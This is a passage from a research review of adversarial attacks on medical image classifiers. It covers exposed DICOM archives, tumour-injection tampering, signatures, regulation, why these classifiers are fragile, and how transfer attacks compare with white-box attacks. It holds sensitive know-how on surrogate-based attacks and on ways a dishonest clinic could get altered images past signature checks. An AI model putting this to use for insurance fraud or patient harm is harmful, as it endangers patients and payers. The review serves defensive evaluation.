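These numbers don't establish a trend because the surveys used different search methods. Decoys can greatly inflate the counts. Security researchers run fake servers, called honeypots, to attract and study intruders, and a scan can easily mistake them for hospital servers. Yaben and colleagues first found 6,646 apparent DICOM servers, then discarded 2,625 as decoys or faulty responses. Another 42 refused the connection. But they didn't check unusual ports or web portals, so they treat their total as a lower bound.

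Some newer headline figures cover more than imaging systems. The 1.2 million in ITN Online's *European Cybersecurity Firm Finds 1+ Million Healthcare Devices, Systems Exposed Online* (2025), for example, includes blood-test machines and hospital management software.

For ethical reasons, Yaben and colleagues only connected to each exposed server and sent a command that checks whether it is working. All 3,979 responded without requiring a login. The researchers presume that such servers would also let strangers read and store images. This is plausible but untested, so a stranger may not be able to replace an X-ray on every exposed server. They also found that 1,551 ran software with known flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely. About half of the services they reached in January had disappeared by April, and few came back, so many may have been temporary installations.

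Read-only access to an archive could still help a transfer attacker. An outsider who copied thousands of X-rays from the target hospital could train a surrogate on them, which would reduce the data disparity. The files may also supply the labels, since TrendAI lists diagnosis codes and examination descriptions among the information that DICOM tags can contain.

Someone who can write to the archive could add or remove a tumour, which is a more powerful attack than a perturbation. Mirsky and colleagues built software that does this to CT scans. It fooled a lung-cancer screening model on every tampered scan, and it fooled three radiologists on nearly all of them before they were told of the tampering. Bortsova and colleagues considered perturbations the likelier attack, arguing that realistic fakes are hard to control and may need large training collections. But Mirsky and colleagues had already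 given reason to doubt that argument, since they trained their software on a free collection of 888 CT scans, and each of its two networks took 26 hours on one graphics card. An intruder who wants to harm a patient or frighten a politician needs the doctor to believe the image, and a perturbation that affects only a model won't achieve that.

### What encryption and signatures protect

If the workstation and the archive properly encrypt their connection, a device on the cable between them can't read the X-ray or alter it unnoticed. DICOM has supported encrypted connections since 1999, but TrendAI found only five of the 3,627 servers in its study on the port reserved for them, though some of the others may encrypt on a different port. Encrypting the connection doesn't protect against changes made before the file is sent or after it arrives.

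A digital signature covers more of the image's journey. The scanner computes a hash of the image, the short code described earlier, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check which device signed the file and whether any pixel has changed since. According to AuntMinnie's *AI malware deceives radiologists with fake tumors on CT*, Mirsky's team wanted hospitals to sign all images as well as encrypt their PACS networks. Signing would expose changes made on the network, in the archive or on a patient's disc, but only if the receiving software checks the signature before resizing or compressing the image, because those steps also change the pixels.

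Neither measure stops a dishonest supplier who controls the signing. If the clinic holds the key, it can perturb the X-ray and then sign it, and the insurer will see a valid signature on an altered image. Locking the key inside the scanner or camera is better, because the clinic then can't sign a file it has edited. For skin photographs, the clinic could still display an altered picture on a screen and photograph it with the approved camera, though this attack is harder because the perturbation would have to survive being photographed. Faking a chest X-ray would be harder still, because the clinic would have to tamper with the machine or X-ray a different patient.

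### What regulators require

In the United States, the maker of an internet-capable medical device must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for handling security flaws and a list of the device's software components. Under its June 2025 guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, the FDA also expects other material, such as an analysis of likely threats and the results of security tests. A January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists adversarial examples among the threats that makers should consider. Neither document is binding or sets a minimum accuracy for classifiers under attack.

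*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and it names adversarial examples among the attacks that developers should guard against. The duty applies "where appropriate" and concerns attempts by "unauthorised third parties". It is unclear whether that wording covers a clinic that is authorised to submit an X-ray but has tampered with it.

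Most diagnostic AI will count as high-risk, because the category covers medical devices that need an outside body's approval, as most AI devices do, according to law firm Taylor Wessing's note *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. But Article 15 won't apply to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices until 2 August 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The date was a year earlier before the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, amended the AI Act.

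The duty may also shrink before it takes effect, because an amendment quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* lets the EU limit requirements in Articles 9 to 15 where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the detailed rules. Developers also lack a technical standard to test against, because by October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the planned standards, on quality management. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte finds shortcomings in Article 15 itself.

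These rules mostly concern products used to diagnose or treat patients. An insurer's software for approving claims generally isn't a medical device, even if it reads X-rays. The AI Act's separate list of high-risk uses, as enacted in 2024, includes pricing health insurance but doesn't mention private insurers' claims decisions. The fraud that first drew attention to these attacks could therefore target software that neither the FDA's device guidance nor Article 15 covers.

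## Are medical image classifiers more fragile than other image classifiers?

Researchers often describe medical classifiers as easier to fool than classifiers of everyday photographs. The precise claim is that a white-box attack with the same perturbation budget reduces a medical classifier's accuracy more. Some papers instead compare the smallest budget at which nearly every attack succeeds, which measures much the same thing. Both comparisons require classifiers that are alike in other respects, such as image size and number of classes, because otherwise a difference between them may be unrelated to whether the images are medical.

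### Six proposed reasons

Three of the usual reasons come from Finlayson and colleagues. Two, already described, are the disagreement among doctors and the shared network designs. The third is that hospitals take images in standard positions and exposures, so a perturbation doesn't have to survive changes of angle or lighting, as it would on a road sign.

These are good reasons to expect attacks on medical models to be practical, but they mostly don't explain why a white-box attack would need a smaller perturbation. An attacker who has the image file and the weights doesn't have to deal with varied lighting or guess the model's design. Ambiguous diagnoses might matter, because borderline images lie close to the decision threshold. Standardised images might also matter, if a small perturbation moves a scan unusually far from the narrow range of the network's training images.

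The other three reasons are that the network may be too large for a simple medical task, its loss may rise too steeply around each image, and it may focus on tissue texture instead of the lesion. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2019) gives all three, and it did more than any other paper to establish the claim that medical classifiers are more fragile.

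### One grey level was enough

Ma and colleagues started with a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it for three two-way decisions: referable retinopathy or not (75,397 training photographs), collapsed lung or no finding (53,219 chest X-rays), and malignant or benign mole (18,438 skin photographs). All images were 224 by 224 pixels. They then ran white-box attacks with budgets from 0.2/255 to 5/255. At 1/255, PGD left almost no correct answers:

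| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered images | After FGSM | After PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 91.03% | 1.15% | 0.00% |
| Chest X-ray | 93.99% | 1.90% | 0.00% |
| Skin | 87.62% | 29.98% | 0.43% |

The paper scales images from -1 to 1 but doesn't specify whether the perturbation budget uses that scale, so 1/255 could mean one grey level or half of one. At 0.3/255, PGD cut the chest classifier's accuracy to 0.56%. Rounding to 8 bits would erase changes that small, so this result is better evidence of the network's sensitivity than of a usable attack.

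The chest classifier also performed poorly on unaltered images, with an AUC of only 0.61, not far above chance. It could reach 94% accuracy with such a low AUC only if one class was much larger than the other and the model usually chose that class. Its collapse under attack is therefore weak evidence about chest classifiers that work well.

Ma and colleagues also added classes to the chest task, first masses and then nodules. Under FGSM at 0.3/255, accuracy was 16.26% with two classes, 10.07% with three and 3.01% with four. Most of this drop remains after accounting for the lower accuracy before the attack. With more classes, an attacker who will accept any wrong answer has more wrong answers to choose from.

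The comparison with photographs is the weakest part of the paper. Ma and colleagues took the perturbation budget for photographs, more than 8/255, from earlier work by Kurakin and colleagues instead of attacking a photograph classifier themselves. That figure is for targeted attacks, in which the network must give one particular wrong answer, whereas their own attacks were untargeted and counted any wrong answer. The two kinds of attack are equivalent when there are only two classes, but ImageNet has 1,000, which makes a targeted attack harder than an untargeted one.

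It is uncertain how much harder targeted attacks are than untargeted ones. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) found in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that targeted attacks needed only modestly larger perturbations, and that the gap narrowed as images got larger. They measured the overall size of the perturbation, not the largest change to a pixel, but their result suggests that the choice of target doesn't explain all of the eightfold difference. But photographs can also be misclassified after a very small perturbation. In the best-known example from Goodfellow and colleagues, a network mistook a panda for a gibbon after a change of about one grey level.

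### Steep loss surfaces and scattered attention

To explain the small budgets, Ma and colleagues moved example images by up to 8/255 in two directions, one taken from the network's own gradient and the other from separately trained surrogates, and plotted the loss for each combination. The loss rose very steeply around medical images but stayed fairly flat around photographs.

This direct comparison is useful evidence, though it covers only a handful of images. But a steep loss is nearly the same thing as fragility, because a small step in a direction where the loss rises quickly does a lot of damage. The steepness itself therefore needs explaining, and Ma and colleagues attribute it to networks that are too large for the task. They noticed that an intermediate layer of ResNet-50 produced simple patterns for medical images and complicated ones for photographs, and concluded that a network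 built to recognize 1,000 kinds of object has far more capacity than it needs to find a lesion.

They also drew saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the loss. In some medical images, the sensitive regions were much larger than in photographs and included areas with no obvious bearing on the diagnosis. Ma and colleagues think the rich texture of tissue distracts the network, but concede that photographs can have complex textures too. In *Adversarial-Robust Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging via Domain Assimilation*, Chen and Luo (2024) also say that texture distracts the network, but they describe the textures as monotonous.

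### Would a smaller network be safer?

Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, tested the explanation based on network size. They trained five networks from random weights on chest X-rays, skin photographs and OCT scans, which show the retina in cross-section. Four were ResNets with 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers. The fifth, CBR-LargeT, was a plain convolutional network with five layers. All of them classified about 95% to 97% of unaltered images correctly. White-box PGD attacks then produced very different accuracies:

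| Images and budget | CBR-LargeT | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, 1 grey level | 88.4% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Skin, 0.1 grey levels | 92.6% | 53.3% | 38.2% | 41.8% | 43.6% |
| OCT, 2 grey levels | 78.4% | 55.9% | 35.2% | 38.0% | 36.1% |

(The paper doesn't give a unit for these budgets, but they make sense only as grey levels.)

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that simpler networks are more robust, and advise hospitals without security expertise to choose the smallest network that performs well enough. The table shows the effect at its largest, because it uses the budgets at which the best and worst networks differed most. Still, it is striking that a chest classifier keeps 88% accuracy where a ResNet-50 keeps 1%, and this shows that a medical classifier doesn't have to lose most of its accuracy at one grey level.

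It is less clear that size is the reason. On X-rays and skin photographs, by far the largest gap in robustness is between the five-layer network, CBR-LargeT, and the eight-layer ResNet, while the ResNets with 20, 32 and 50 layers show no steady trend. CBR-LargeT's filters cover 7 by 7 pixels, and from the published design it has about 8.5 million weights. An eight-layer ResNet with the usual 3 by 3 filters normally has far fewer. The most robust network therefore probably had more weights than the eight-layer ResNet, which fits poorly with the theory that medical networks are fragile because they have too many.

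The skip connections in ResNets, which let a layer's input bypass the layer, may also matter. Bortsova and colleagues cite earlier work in which these connections made networks more vulnerable. Training matters too. When Rodriguez and colleagues used adversarial training, which mixes perturbed images into the training data, the effect of network size depended on the task. ResNet-50 became the most robust network for OCT scans, with 68.0% accuracy under perturbations of 4 grey levels, against 47.3% for ResNet-8. On chest X-rays with perturbations of 10 grey levels, ResNet-8 did better, with 82.1% accuracy against 61.1% for ResNet-50.

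Rodriguez and colleagues say that larger networks tend to be more robust on photographs, but they didn't train any of their five networks on photographs. Their experiment compares medical classifiers only with one another, so it can't show that medicine is a special case.

### Making scans look like photographs

Chen and Luo propose a different cause, the difference between the photographs used to pre-train a network and the scans it later classifies. They plotted the number of pixels at each brightness level. The plots were similar for scans of one type but varied a lot for ImageNet photographs, even within one class. Scans are also usually grey, unlike the photographs.

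If this gap makes networks fragile, narrowing it should make them more robust. Chen and Luo placed two small trainable modules in front of three pre-trained networks. The first processes a scan's texture and the second adds colour, so the network receives something more like a photograph. In their main example, three of four attack methods at 1/255 cut the ordinary network's accuracy below 20%, and the fourth cut it to about 30%. With the modules, accuracy stayed between about 60% and 90%. At 3/255, the ordinary network got almost nothing right, while the modified one kept about 40% accuracy under two of the attacks.

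This result is consistent with the theory, but the extra layers may have helped for another reason, such as smoothing away fine detail. The experiment lacked an obvious control, a module of the same size that leaves the scan grey. The method also failed on breast ultrasound, where the researchers had only 420 images. They attributed the failure to complex textures. Colour can't be the general explanation, because retinal and skin photographs are already in colour, and the classifiers that Ma and colleagues trained on them lost accuracy under attack as drastically as the X-ray classifier did. Chen and Luo relied on that earlier paper for the claim that medical models are more fragile, and didn't attack any photograph classifiers themselves.

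### Cancer scans, handwritten digits and small photographs

A team at Yale did attack both kinds of model. Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021), in *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models*, fine-tuned the same pre-trained network, VGG16, on five collections. Three came from cancer care: lung nodules on CT, breast lesions on mammograms and brain lesions on MRI. The other two were MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. With a PGD budget of 0.002, or about half a grey level on a scale from 0 to 1, the results were far apart:

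| Model | Unaltered images | After PGD at 0.002 | After PGD at 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 75.41% | 26.92% | 25.64% |
| Mammogram | 76.43% | 27.68% | 23.93% |
| MRI | 93.64% | 24.32% | 6.36% |
| MNIST | 99.13% | 99.05% | 99.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.13% | 81.93% | 71.90% |

The attack changed even more of the medical models' predictions than these accuracies suggest. The MRI model misclassified 6.36% of unaltered images, and its accuracy after the stronger attack was also 6.36%. By a perturbation budget of 0.004, the attack had probably reversed every MRI prediction, most likely because it pushed each image away from the model's own answer rather than from the true label. With only two classes, this would make every right answer wrong and every wrong answer right. The mammogram model shows the same pattern at a slightly larger budget.

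*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, cites the figures for 0.004 (which it gives as 25.6%, 23.9% and 6.4%) as evidence that medical models are much less stable than models trained on photographs. But the differences among these figures mostly reflect how many mistakes each model made before the attack, so they don't mean that MRI models are more fragile than CT models.

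The medical and non-medical models were also not well matched. The medical models had two classes and between about 1,100 and 2,700 training images before augmentation, while the others had ten classes and tens of thousands of training images. Two of the medical models were also much less accurate to begin with, although the MRI model started out more accurate than the CIFAR-10 model and its accuracy still fell much further.

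Image size may matter most. The CT and MRI models received images of 224 by 224 pixels and the mammogram model 116 by 116, but the digits and photographs were only 32 by 32. The weighted sum described earlier, which an attack moves by $\epsilon m n$ (budget times average weight times number of values), gives a rough idea of the effect. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as one of 32 by 32. A model that reads more values usually gives each one less weight. If $m$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, which would keep the sum's ordinary variation constant for independent pixels, the effect of the attack still grows by

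$$\frac{49}{\sqrt{49}} = 7 \text{ times}.$$

The MRI model's accuracy fell below 50% at a budget between 0.001 and 0.002, while the CIFAR-10 model's did so only above 0.01, roughly five to ten times as much. Image size could explain a gap of about this size, though the estimate is crude because neighbouring pixels aren't independent. This explanation fits the mammogram model less well, because that model failed at an equally small budget with a smaller image.

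Direct evidence supports the same conclusion. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank high-resolution images to several sizes, changing the number of pixels but not the subject. Across a range of network designs, attacks needed steadily smaller perturbations to reach a given success rate as resolution rose.

### A closer match

In the fairest comparison, Konz and Mazurowski (2024) found in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* that medical models were substantially more vulnerable than non-medical ones, even under similar training conditions. They trained six convolutional networks on each of seven radiology collections and four non-medical ones: ImageNet, CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN (photographed house numbers). Every task had two classes, every image was 224 by 224 pixels, and every training set had between 500 and 1,750 images.

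| Did the study match... | Ma and colleagues | Joel and colleagues | Konz and Mazurowski |
|---|---|---|---|
| the attack? | No, untargeted against targeted | Yes | Yes |
| the number of classes? | No | No, 2 against 10 | Yes, 2 |
| image size? | With ImageNet only | No, 224 or 116 pixels against 32 | Yes, 224 pixels |
| training-set size? | No | No | Yes |
| accuracy before the attack? | No | No | No |

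Konz and Mazurowski link the difference to what they call label sharpness, a measure of how similar two images can be and still have different labels. They estimate it from 1,000 images as

$$\hat{K} = \max_{j,k} \frac{|y_j - y_k|}{\lVert x_j - x_k \rVert},$$

where $x_j$ and $x_k$ are two images and $y_j$ and $y_k$ are their labels, 0 or 1. The top of the fraction is 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they match, so the measure depends only on the closest pair of images with different labels. A small tumour can change the label of a breast scan while leaving nearly all of the scan as it was. Two photographs of different objects usually differ almost everywhere. Typical values were about 0.00025 for the medical collections and 0.0001 for the others, which means that the closest medical pair was about two and a half times closer together. A classifier that has to change its answer over such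 a short distance leaves less room for a perturbation, and robustness did fall as label sharpness rose.

This explanation is more convincing than the one based on network size, because it predicts which collections will be fragile and the researchers checked that prediction. If label sharpness is the cause, a classifier that separates two similar species of sparrow should be fragile too, and a medical classifier with an easy task should be fairly robust. The non-medical tasks in this study used randomly chosen pairs of classes, and many of those pairs would be easy to tell apart.

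The comparison wasn't perfectly matched, either. CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN images are at most 32 pixels wide, so enlarging them to 224 pixels adds pixels but no detail. The medical models also tended to make more mistakes on unaltered images, and a less accurate model may have more images near its decision threshold. The medical collections were all radiology, so the result doesn't cover skin photographs, retinal photographs or tissue slides.

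### A weakness that photographs share

Even if medical classifiers are more fragile, they may fail for the same reason as other classifiers. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns that help a network predict the label but mean nothing to a person and change with a tiny perturbation. Earlier research had found such patterns in photographs.

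They trained a network on each of five medical collections, then perturbed the training images until the network assigned each one a randomly chosen class, and relabelled the image with that class. To a doctor, the resulting training set would look like ordinary images with the wrong labels. A second network trained only on this set still predicted the true labels of unaltered test images well, reaching 81.6% accuracy on pneumonia X-rays, where guessing gives 50%, and 59.2% on tissue images, where guessing gives 11%. It could only have learned from the patterns the perturbations added.

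The original networks relied on such patterns too. A white-box attack at 4/255 cut their accuracy to 0.04% or less on images of only 32 by 32 pixels, so small images don't protect a medical classifier at that budget. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to between 57% and 74% but lowered accuracy on unaltered tissue images from 88.6% to 76.1%, so a developer who wants to remove the weakness has to give up some correct diagnoses. Mouton and colleagues didn't test photograph classifiers, so their results can't show which kind of model depends more on these patterns.

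### Does this fragility help a transfer attacker?

There is strong evidence that the standard medical networks tested so far are very fragile under white-box attacks, and radiology models seem more fragile than comparable models of everyday images. But a transfer attacker can exploit a steep loss surface only if the direction found on the surrogate model also steeply raises the target's loss.

Bortsova and colleagues, replying to Ma and colleagues, doubted that medical systems are very easy to attack in practice, because perturbations in their own transfer attacks became visible before they became highly effective. They based this on networks trained from random weights and judged visibility mainly by eye. Their finding doesn't hold for every pair of models. In the same paper, they report that a barely visible perturbation completely reversed the ranking of a retinal classifier when the target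 and surrogate shared a design and ImageNet pre-training.

Their other objection, which also applies to white-box comparisons, is that a budget limits how much each pixel changes, not how noticeable the change is. At a budget of 2.55 grey levels, Bortsova and colleagues could already see the perturbation on chest X-rays, but could hardly see it on retinal photographs or tissue slides. Curl and colleagues likewise note that a success rate doesn't measure how visible a perturbation is. A chest X-ray classifier might therefore fail at a smaller budget than a photograph classifier and still be no easier to fool unnoticed.

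## How much weaker are transfer attacks than attacks with full access?

In studies that ran both kinds of attack on the same medical classifiers, transfer attacks ranged from doing as much damage as the white-box attack to doing less than a fifth as much. Part of this variation comes from how closely the surrogate resembled the target. The way researchers count successes also affects the results and can make a weak attack look strong.

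### A surrogate built like the target

Finlayson and colleagues ran the best-known comparison. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights for each of three tasks: detecting referable retinopathy, collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and malignant moles. For the white-box attack, they ran 20 steps of PGD on the target model, with a budget of 0.02. For the transfer attack, they ran the same procedure on a separately trained network of the same design.

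The white-box attack reduced accuracy to zero on every task. After the transfer attack, the retinal classifier labelled 0.01% of images correctly, the chest classifier 15.1% and the skin classifier 37.9%. The classifiers' average confidence was between 90.9% and 92.6%, within four points of its level on unaltered images.

One way to compare the attacks is to calculate what share of the target's accuracy each one removes:

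$$\text{share removed} = \frac{A_{clean} - A_{attack}}{A_{clean}}$$

The white-box attack reduced accuracy by 100% every time, relative to accuracy on unaltered images. The transfer attack reduced it by almost 100% on retinal photographs, 84% on chest X-rays and 57% on skin photographs.

Finlayson and colleagues also tested adversarial patches, which are visible computed patterns that cover part of an image. Patches computed on the surrogate reduced the target's accuracy to 3.9% on retinal photographs, 9.7% on chest X-rays and 1.4% on skin photographs. On chest and skin images, the patches transferred better than the small perturbations, probably because a patch can change the pixels it covers by any amount. A dermatologist would notice a patch, so the attack suits only systems where nobody checks the images.

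As a control, they pasted in patches made from real images that the classifier had most confidently assigned to the attacker's target class. Accuracy stayed between 67.5% and 92.1%, so the computed pattern did most of the harm. On the chest classifier, the control patches lowered accuracy only from 94.9% to 92.1% but cut AUC from 0.937 to 0.539, which is close to guessing, so reporting accuracy alone would have hidden the damage.

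### Surrogates of a different design

Transfer attacks did less damage in studies where the surrogate and the target had different designs. Asgari Taghanaki, Das and Hamarneh (2018), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, trained two large convolutional networks from random weights to separate diseased chest X-rays from clear ones. PGD computed on the target cut its accuracy from 70–73% to zero, while PGD computed on the other network cut it to 43–58%. The test set had 200 images, so chance could shift each of these figures by about seven points.

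Their software searched for the smallest change that fooled the surrogate, rather than using a fixed budget. When an attack on a diseased X-ray succeeded, the network gave its wrong answer a probability of only about 0.50 to 0.55, barely past the threshold. Suppose an X-ray needs a change of 1 grey level to fool the surrogate and 1.3 to fool the target. The search stops at 1, so the target still classifies the X-ray correctly, although a change of 2 would have fooled both. These results therefore probably understate what a transfer attack can do.

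In *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018) fine-tuned three ImageNet networks to sort skin lesions into ten classes, using half of their 1,300 images for training. FGSM perturbations computed on a surrogate network of another design cut the accuracy of Inception-v3 from 71% to about 56%, of Inception-v4 from 81% to about 44%, and of MobileNet, a much smaller network, from 80% to about 31%. The paper describes all its attacks as black-box, so it has no white-box score for comparison. DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the surrogate's decision boundary, transferred poorly, as one would expect, and MobileNet still labelled about 73% of the images correctly.

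Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026) report the largest gap, in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*. They trained networks to detect malaria parasites in images of blood cells. The target was Swin-Tiny, a vision transformer that they compressed for use on small devices, and the surrogate was MobileNetV3, a convolutional network. White-box PGD with a budget of 0.03 reduced the transformer's accuracy to zero. The transfer attack left its accuracy at 81% even with a budget of 0.1, which is about 25 grey levels if intensities run from 0 to 1, as the paper's formulas imply. However, the accuracies the paper reports under attack are all whole percentages, which would be odd for a test set of more than 4,000 images and suggests that the researchers attacked a sample of about 100.

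| Study and images | Surrogate's training data and starting weights | Budget | Unaltered images | White-box attack | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finlayson and colleagues, retina | Target's data; ImageNet | 0.02, scale not stated | 91.0% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Finlayson and colleagues, chest X-ray | Target's data; ImageNet | 0.02, scale not stated | 94.9% | 0.00% | 15.1% |
| Finlayson and colleagues, skin | Target's data; ImageNet | 0.02, scale not stated | 87.6% | 0.00% | 37.9% |
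| Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, chest X-ray, PGD | Target's data; random | None; smallest change that fools the surrogate | 70–73% | 0% | 43–58% |
| Paschali and colleagues, skin, FGSM | Target's data; ImageNet | Not stated | 71–81% | Not reported | 28–57% |
| Hasan and colleagues, blood cells, PGD | Target's data; ImageNet | 0.03 white-box, 0.1 transfer | 98% | 0% | 81% |

By the measure above, the transfer attack removed 19% to 39% of the accuracy in the study by Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, and about 17% in the malaria study. We can't tell from the table how much of the weakness comes from the difference in design, because the studies also used different images, budgets and stopping rules.

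In every row, the surrogate was trained on data from the same collection as the target. Bortsova and colleagues noted that this was true of the three early studies and of every other study of transfer attacks on medical imaging up to then. This is realistic if the developer trained the target on a collection that anyone can download. An outsider attacking a model trained on a hospital's private records would have to use other patients' images, which usually weakens the attack further.

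### What counts as a success?

Many papers report an attack success rate instead of accuracy. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a 2026 review of transfer attacks, defines this rate as the target model's misclassification rate on the altered images, so an image that the model mislabelled before the attack counts as a success.

Let $e$ be the target's error rate on unaltered images and $s$ the share of its correct answers that the attack overturns. If the attack doesn't correct any mistakes, the reported rate is

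$$r = e + (1 - e)\,s.$$

If a classifier is wrong on 25% of unaltered images, an attack that does nothing has a "success rate" of 25%. If the attack changes a tenth of the correct answers to wrong ones, the rate is 32.5%.

The misclassification rate after an attack can overstate the attack's effect because it includes errors the network already made. In tests by Mouton and colleagues on breast images, a white-box attack lowered one adversarially trained network's balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, from 74.8% to 64.8%. The misclassification rate after the attack was therefore about 35%, but about 25 points of that were present before it.

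*LatAtk* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which perturbs only the diseased area of a skin or retinal photograph, uses a different formula. It counts a success when the surrogate labelled the original image correctly and the target mislabels the altered one, whether or not the target labelled the original correctly. If both networks are right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, this formula gives a 16% success rate on unaltered images. Real networks often fail on the same images, which would lower that figure.

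Li and colleagues report an average success rate of 90.3% for five-class retinal grading, which is much too high for ordinary error to explain. Their average for the two-way skin decision was only 37.4%, and ordinary error could account for a sizeable part of that. These averages also seem to include cases in which the surrogate and the target were the same network, which are white-box attacks. The paper gives the perturbation budget as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another, which would be 2.55 and 25.5 grey levels on a scale from 0 to 1.

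A weak white-box attack can also make the gap between transfer and full-access attacks look too small. In Hasan and colleagues' malaria study, the compressed transformer kept 68% accuracy under FGSM but 0% under PGD. If they had used only FGSM as the white-box attack, their transfer attack, which left 81% accuracy, would have looked almost as strong as an attack with full access.

### How much harm would random noise do?

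Random noise also causes some errors, so a study needs to show that the computed pattern does more harm than noise of similar strength. Paschali and colleagues added random noise that changed the skin images about as much as their attacks did, by a standard measure of image similarity. The noise cut MobileNet's accuracy from 80% to 65%. FGSM perturbations made on the other networks cut it from 80% to about 31%, so noise could explain roughly a third of that drop.

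MobileNet was more accurate under DeepFool's perturbations than under random noise. The same was true for a third method, which changes only the most influential pixels. Without the noise control, the drop from 80% to about 73% under DeepFool would have looked like modest transfer.

The effect of noise also depends on the budget. As a control, Bortsova and colleagues moved the pixel changes from their attacks to random positions. At a budget of 0.02, these shuffled perturbations had almost no effect on their retinal classifiers. At 0.06, FGSM cut the AUC from 0.86 to 0.33, and the shuffled version cut it to 0.73, so about a quarter of the damage at that budget came from degrading the image.

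Altering an image to fool one network can even raise another's accuracy. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues reduced the contrast of X-rays until one network failed, then gave the altered X-rays to a second network. Its accuracy rose from 70% to 81%, and they don't explain why.

### When a larger budget changes almost nothing

The highest transfer rates in recent work come from Curl and colleagues, who tested seven attack methods on four medical collections. As they raised the perturbation budget in steps from 2/255 to 32/255, transfer success stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% among convolutional networks and between 91.4% and 92.8% among vision transformers. Taken at face value, these figures mean that an attacker with access to any one of the transformers could make the others mislabel nine images in ten with a barely visible change.

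But these were ImageNet networks without fine-tuning, and every image they mislabelled counted as a successful attack. Curl and colleagues don't report accuracy on unaltered images, so a reader can't subtract the errors the networks would have made without the attack.

Those errors were probably very common. To measure an ImageNet network's error rate on medical images, researchers would have to attach a new, untrained output layer or match object classes to disease labels. The paper doesn't specify which method the researchers used. An untrained layer would do roughly as well as guessing. The tissue, skin and retinal collections have nine, seven and five classes, so random guesses would be wrong 88.9%, 85.7% and 80.0% of the time, or 84.9% on average.

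The reported rates are close to that. For convolutional networks, average transfer success was 52.8% on the chest collection and between 75.5% and 79.0% over all four collections. The average for the other three must therefore lie between

$$\frac{4 \times 75.5 - 52.8}{3} \approx 83.1\% \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{4 \times 79.0 - 52.8}{3} \approx 87.7\%.$$

If a network were guessing, an attack that had no effect on it would score about the same. This is an inference from the paper's stated method, and the network's accuracy on unaltered images could disprove it.

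Other results in the paper fit the same explanation. Ordinary errors don't depend on the budget, so the success rate would stay flat as the budget grew. Transfer attacks on trained classifiers usually get stronger with a larger budget. When Bortsova and colleagues raised the budget from 0.01 to 0.06, the AUC of their tissue classifiers after a transferred PGD attack fell from 0.73 to 0.36.

The choice of surrogate also made little difference in the experiments by Curl and colleagues. Inception-v3 mislabelled between 81.2% and 82.4% of images whichever network supplied the perturbation, and ResNet-50 between 72.0% and 73.5%. Each target would have a steady rate like this if most of the counted successes were errors the target would have made without the attack.

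White-box attacks, which use the target's own gradients, had success rates between 93.1% and 94.1% on convolutional networks, well above the transfer rate. One attack nearly matched them in the transfer setting by combining the gradients of all the surrogates in a family. It reached 92.3%, while the other methods each reached about 81%. But the same networks served as both surrogates and targets, and the paper doesn't mention leaving the target out of the combination. The attack may therefore have used the target's gradients, which would make it partly a white-box attack.

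Curl and colleagues conclude that an attack's success rate is almost unrelated to the size or visibility of the perturbation, and they sensibly recommend reporting several measures. But they may have found so little relationship only because the networks would have mislabelled many of the images at any perturbation budget.

### What a credible test would include

A hospital that wants to know whether an outsider could fool its retinal classifier should first record the classifier's accuracy and AUC on unaltered photographs, then calculate the attack's success rate using only images the classifier labelled correctly. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), a study of attacks on defended image models, goes further and mostly uses 500 samples that every surrogate and target classified correctly before the attack. This makes comparisons between models fair, but probably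 removes many borderline images, which are the easiest to push across a threshold and the most useful to a fraudster.

The hospital would then make three altered versions of each photograph, all with the same limit on pixel changes, stated in grey levels. The first would contain a perturbation computed on a surrogate, the second the same pixel changes in shuffled positions, and the third a perturbation computed on the classifier itself (a white-box attack). If the surrogate's perturbation does no more harm than the shuffled one, the attack hasn't transferred. The white-box attack shows how much damage is possible and helps to catch faulty code. Bortsova and colleagues, summarising earlier advice, note that a white-box attack with many steps should do better than one with a single step.

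The strongest attack with full access isn't always the strongest when transferred, so the hospital should try several methods. On the retinal classifiers that Bortsova and colleagues tested, transferred FGSM cut the AUC to 0.44 and transferred PGD only to 0.56, both with a perturbation budget of 0.02. PGD may follow details of the surrogate that the target doesn't share. The hospital should also test several budgets, to see whether the damage grows and because the largest budget that people fail to notice differs between kinds of image.

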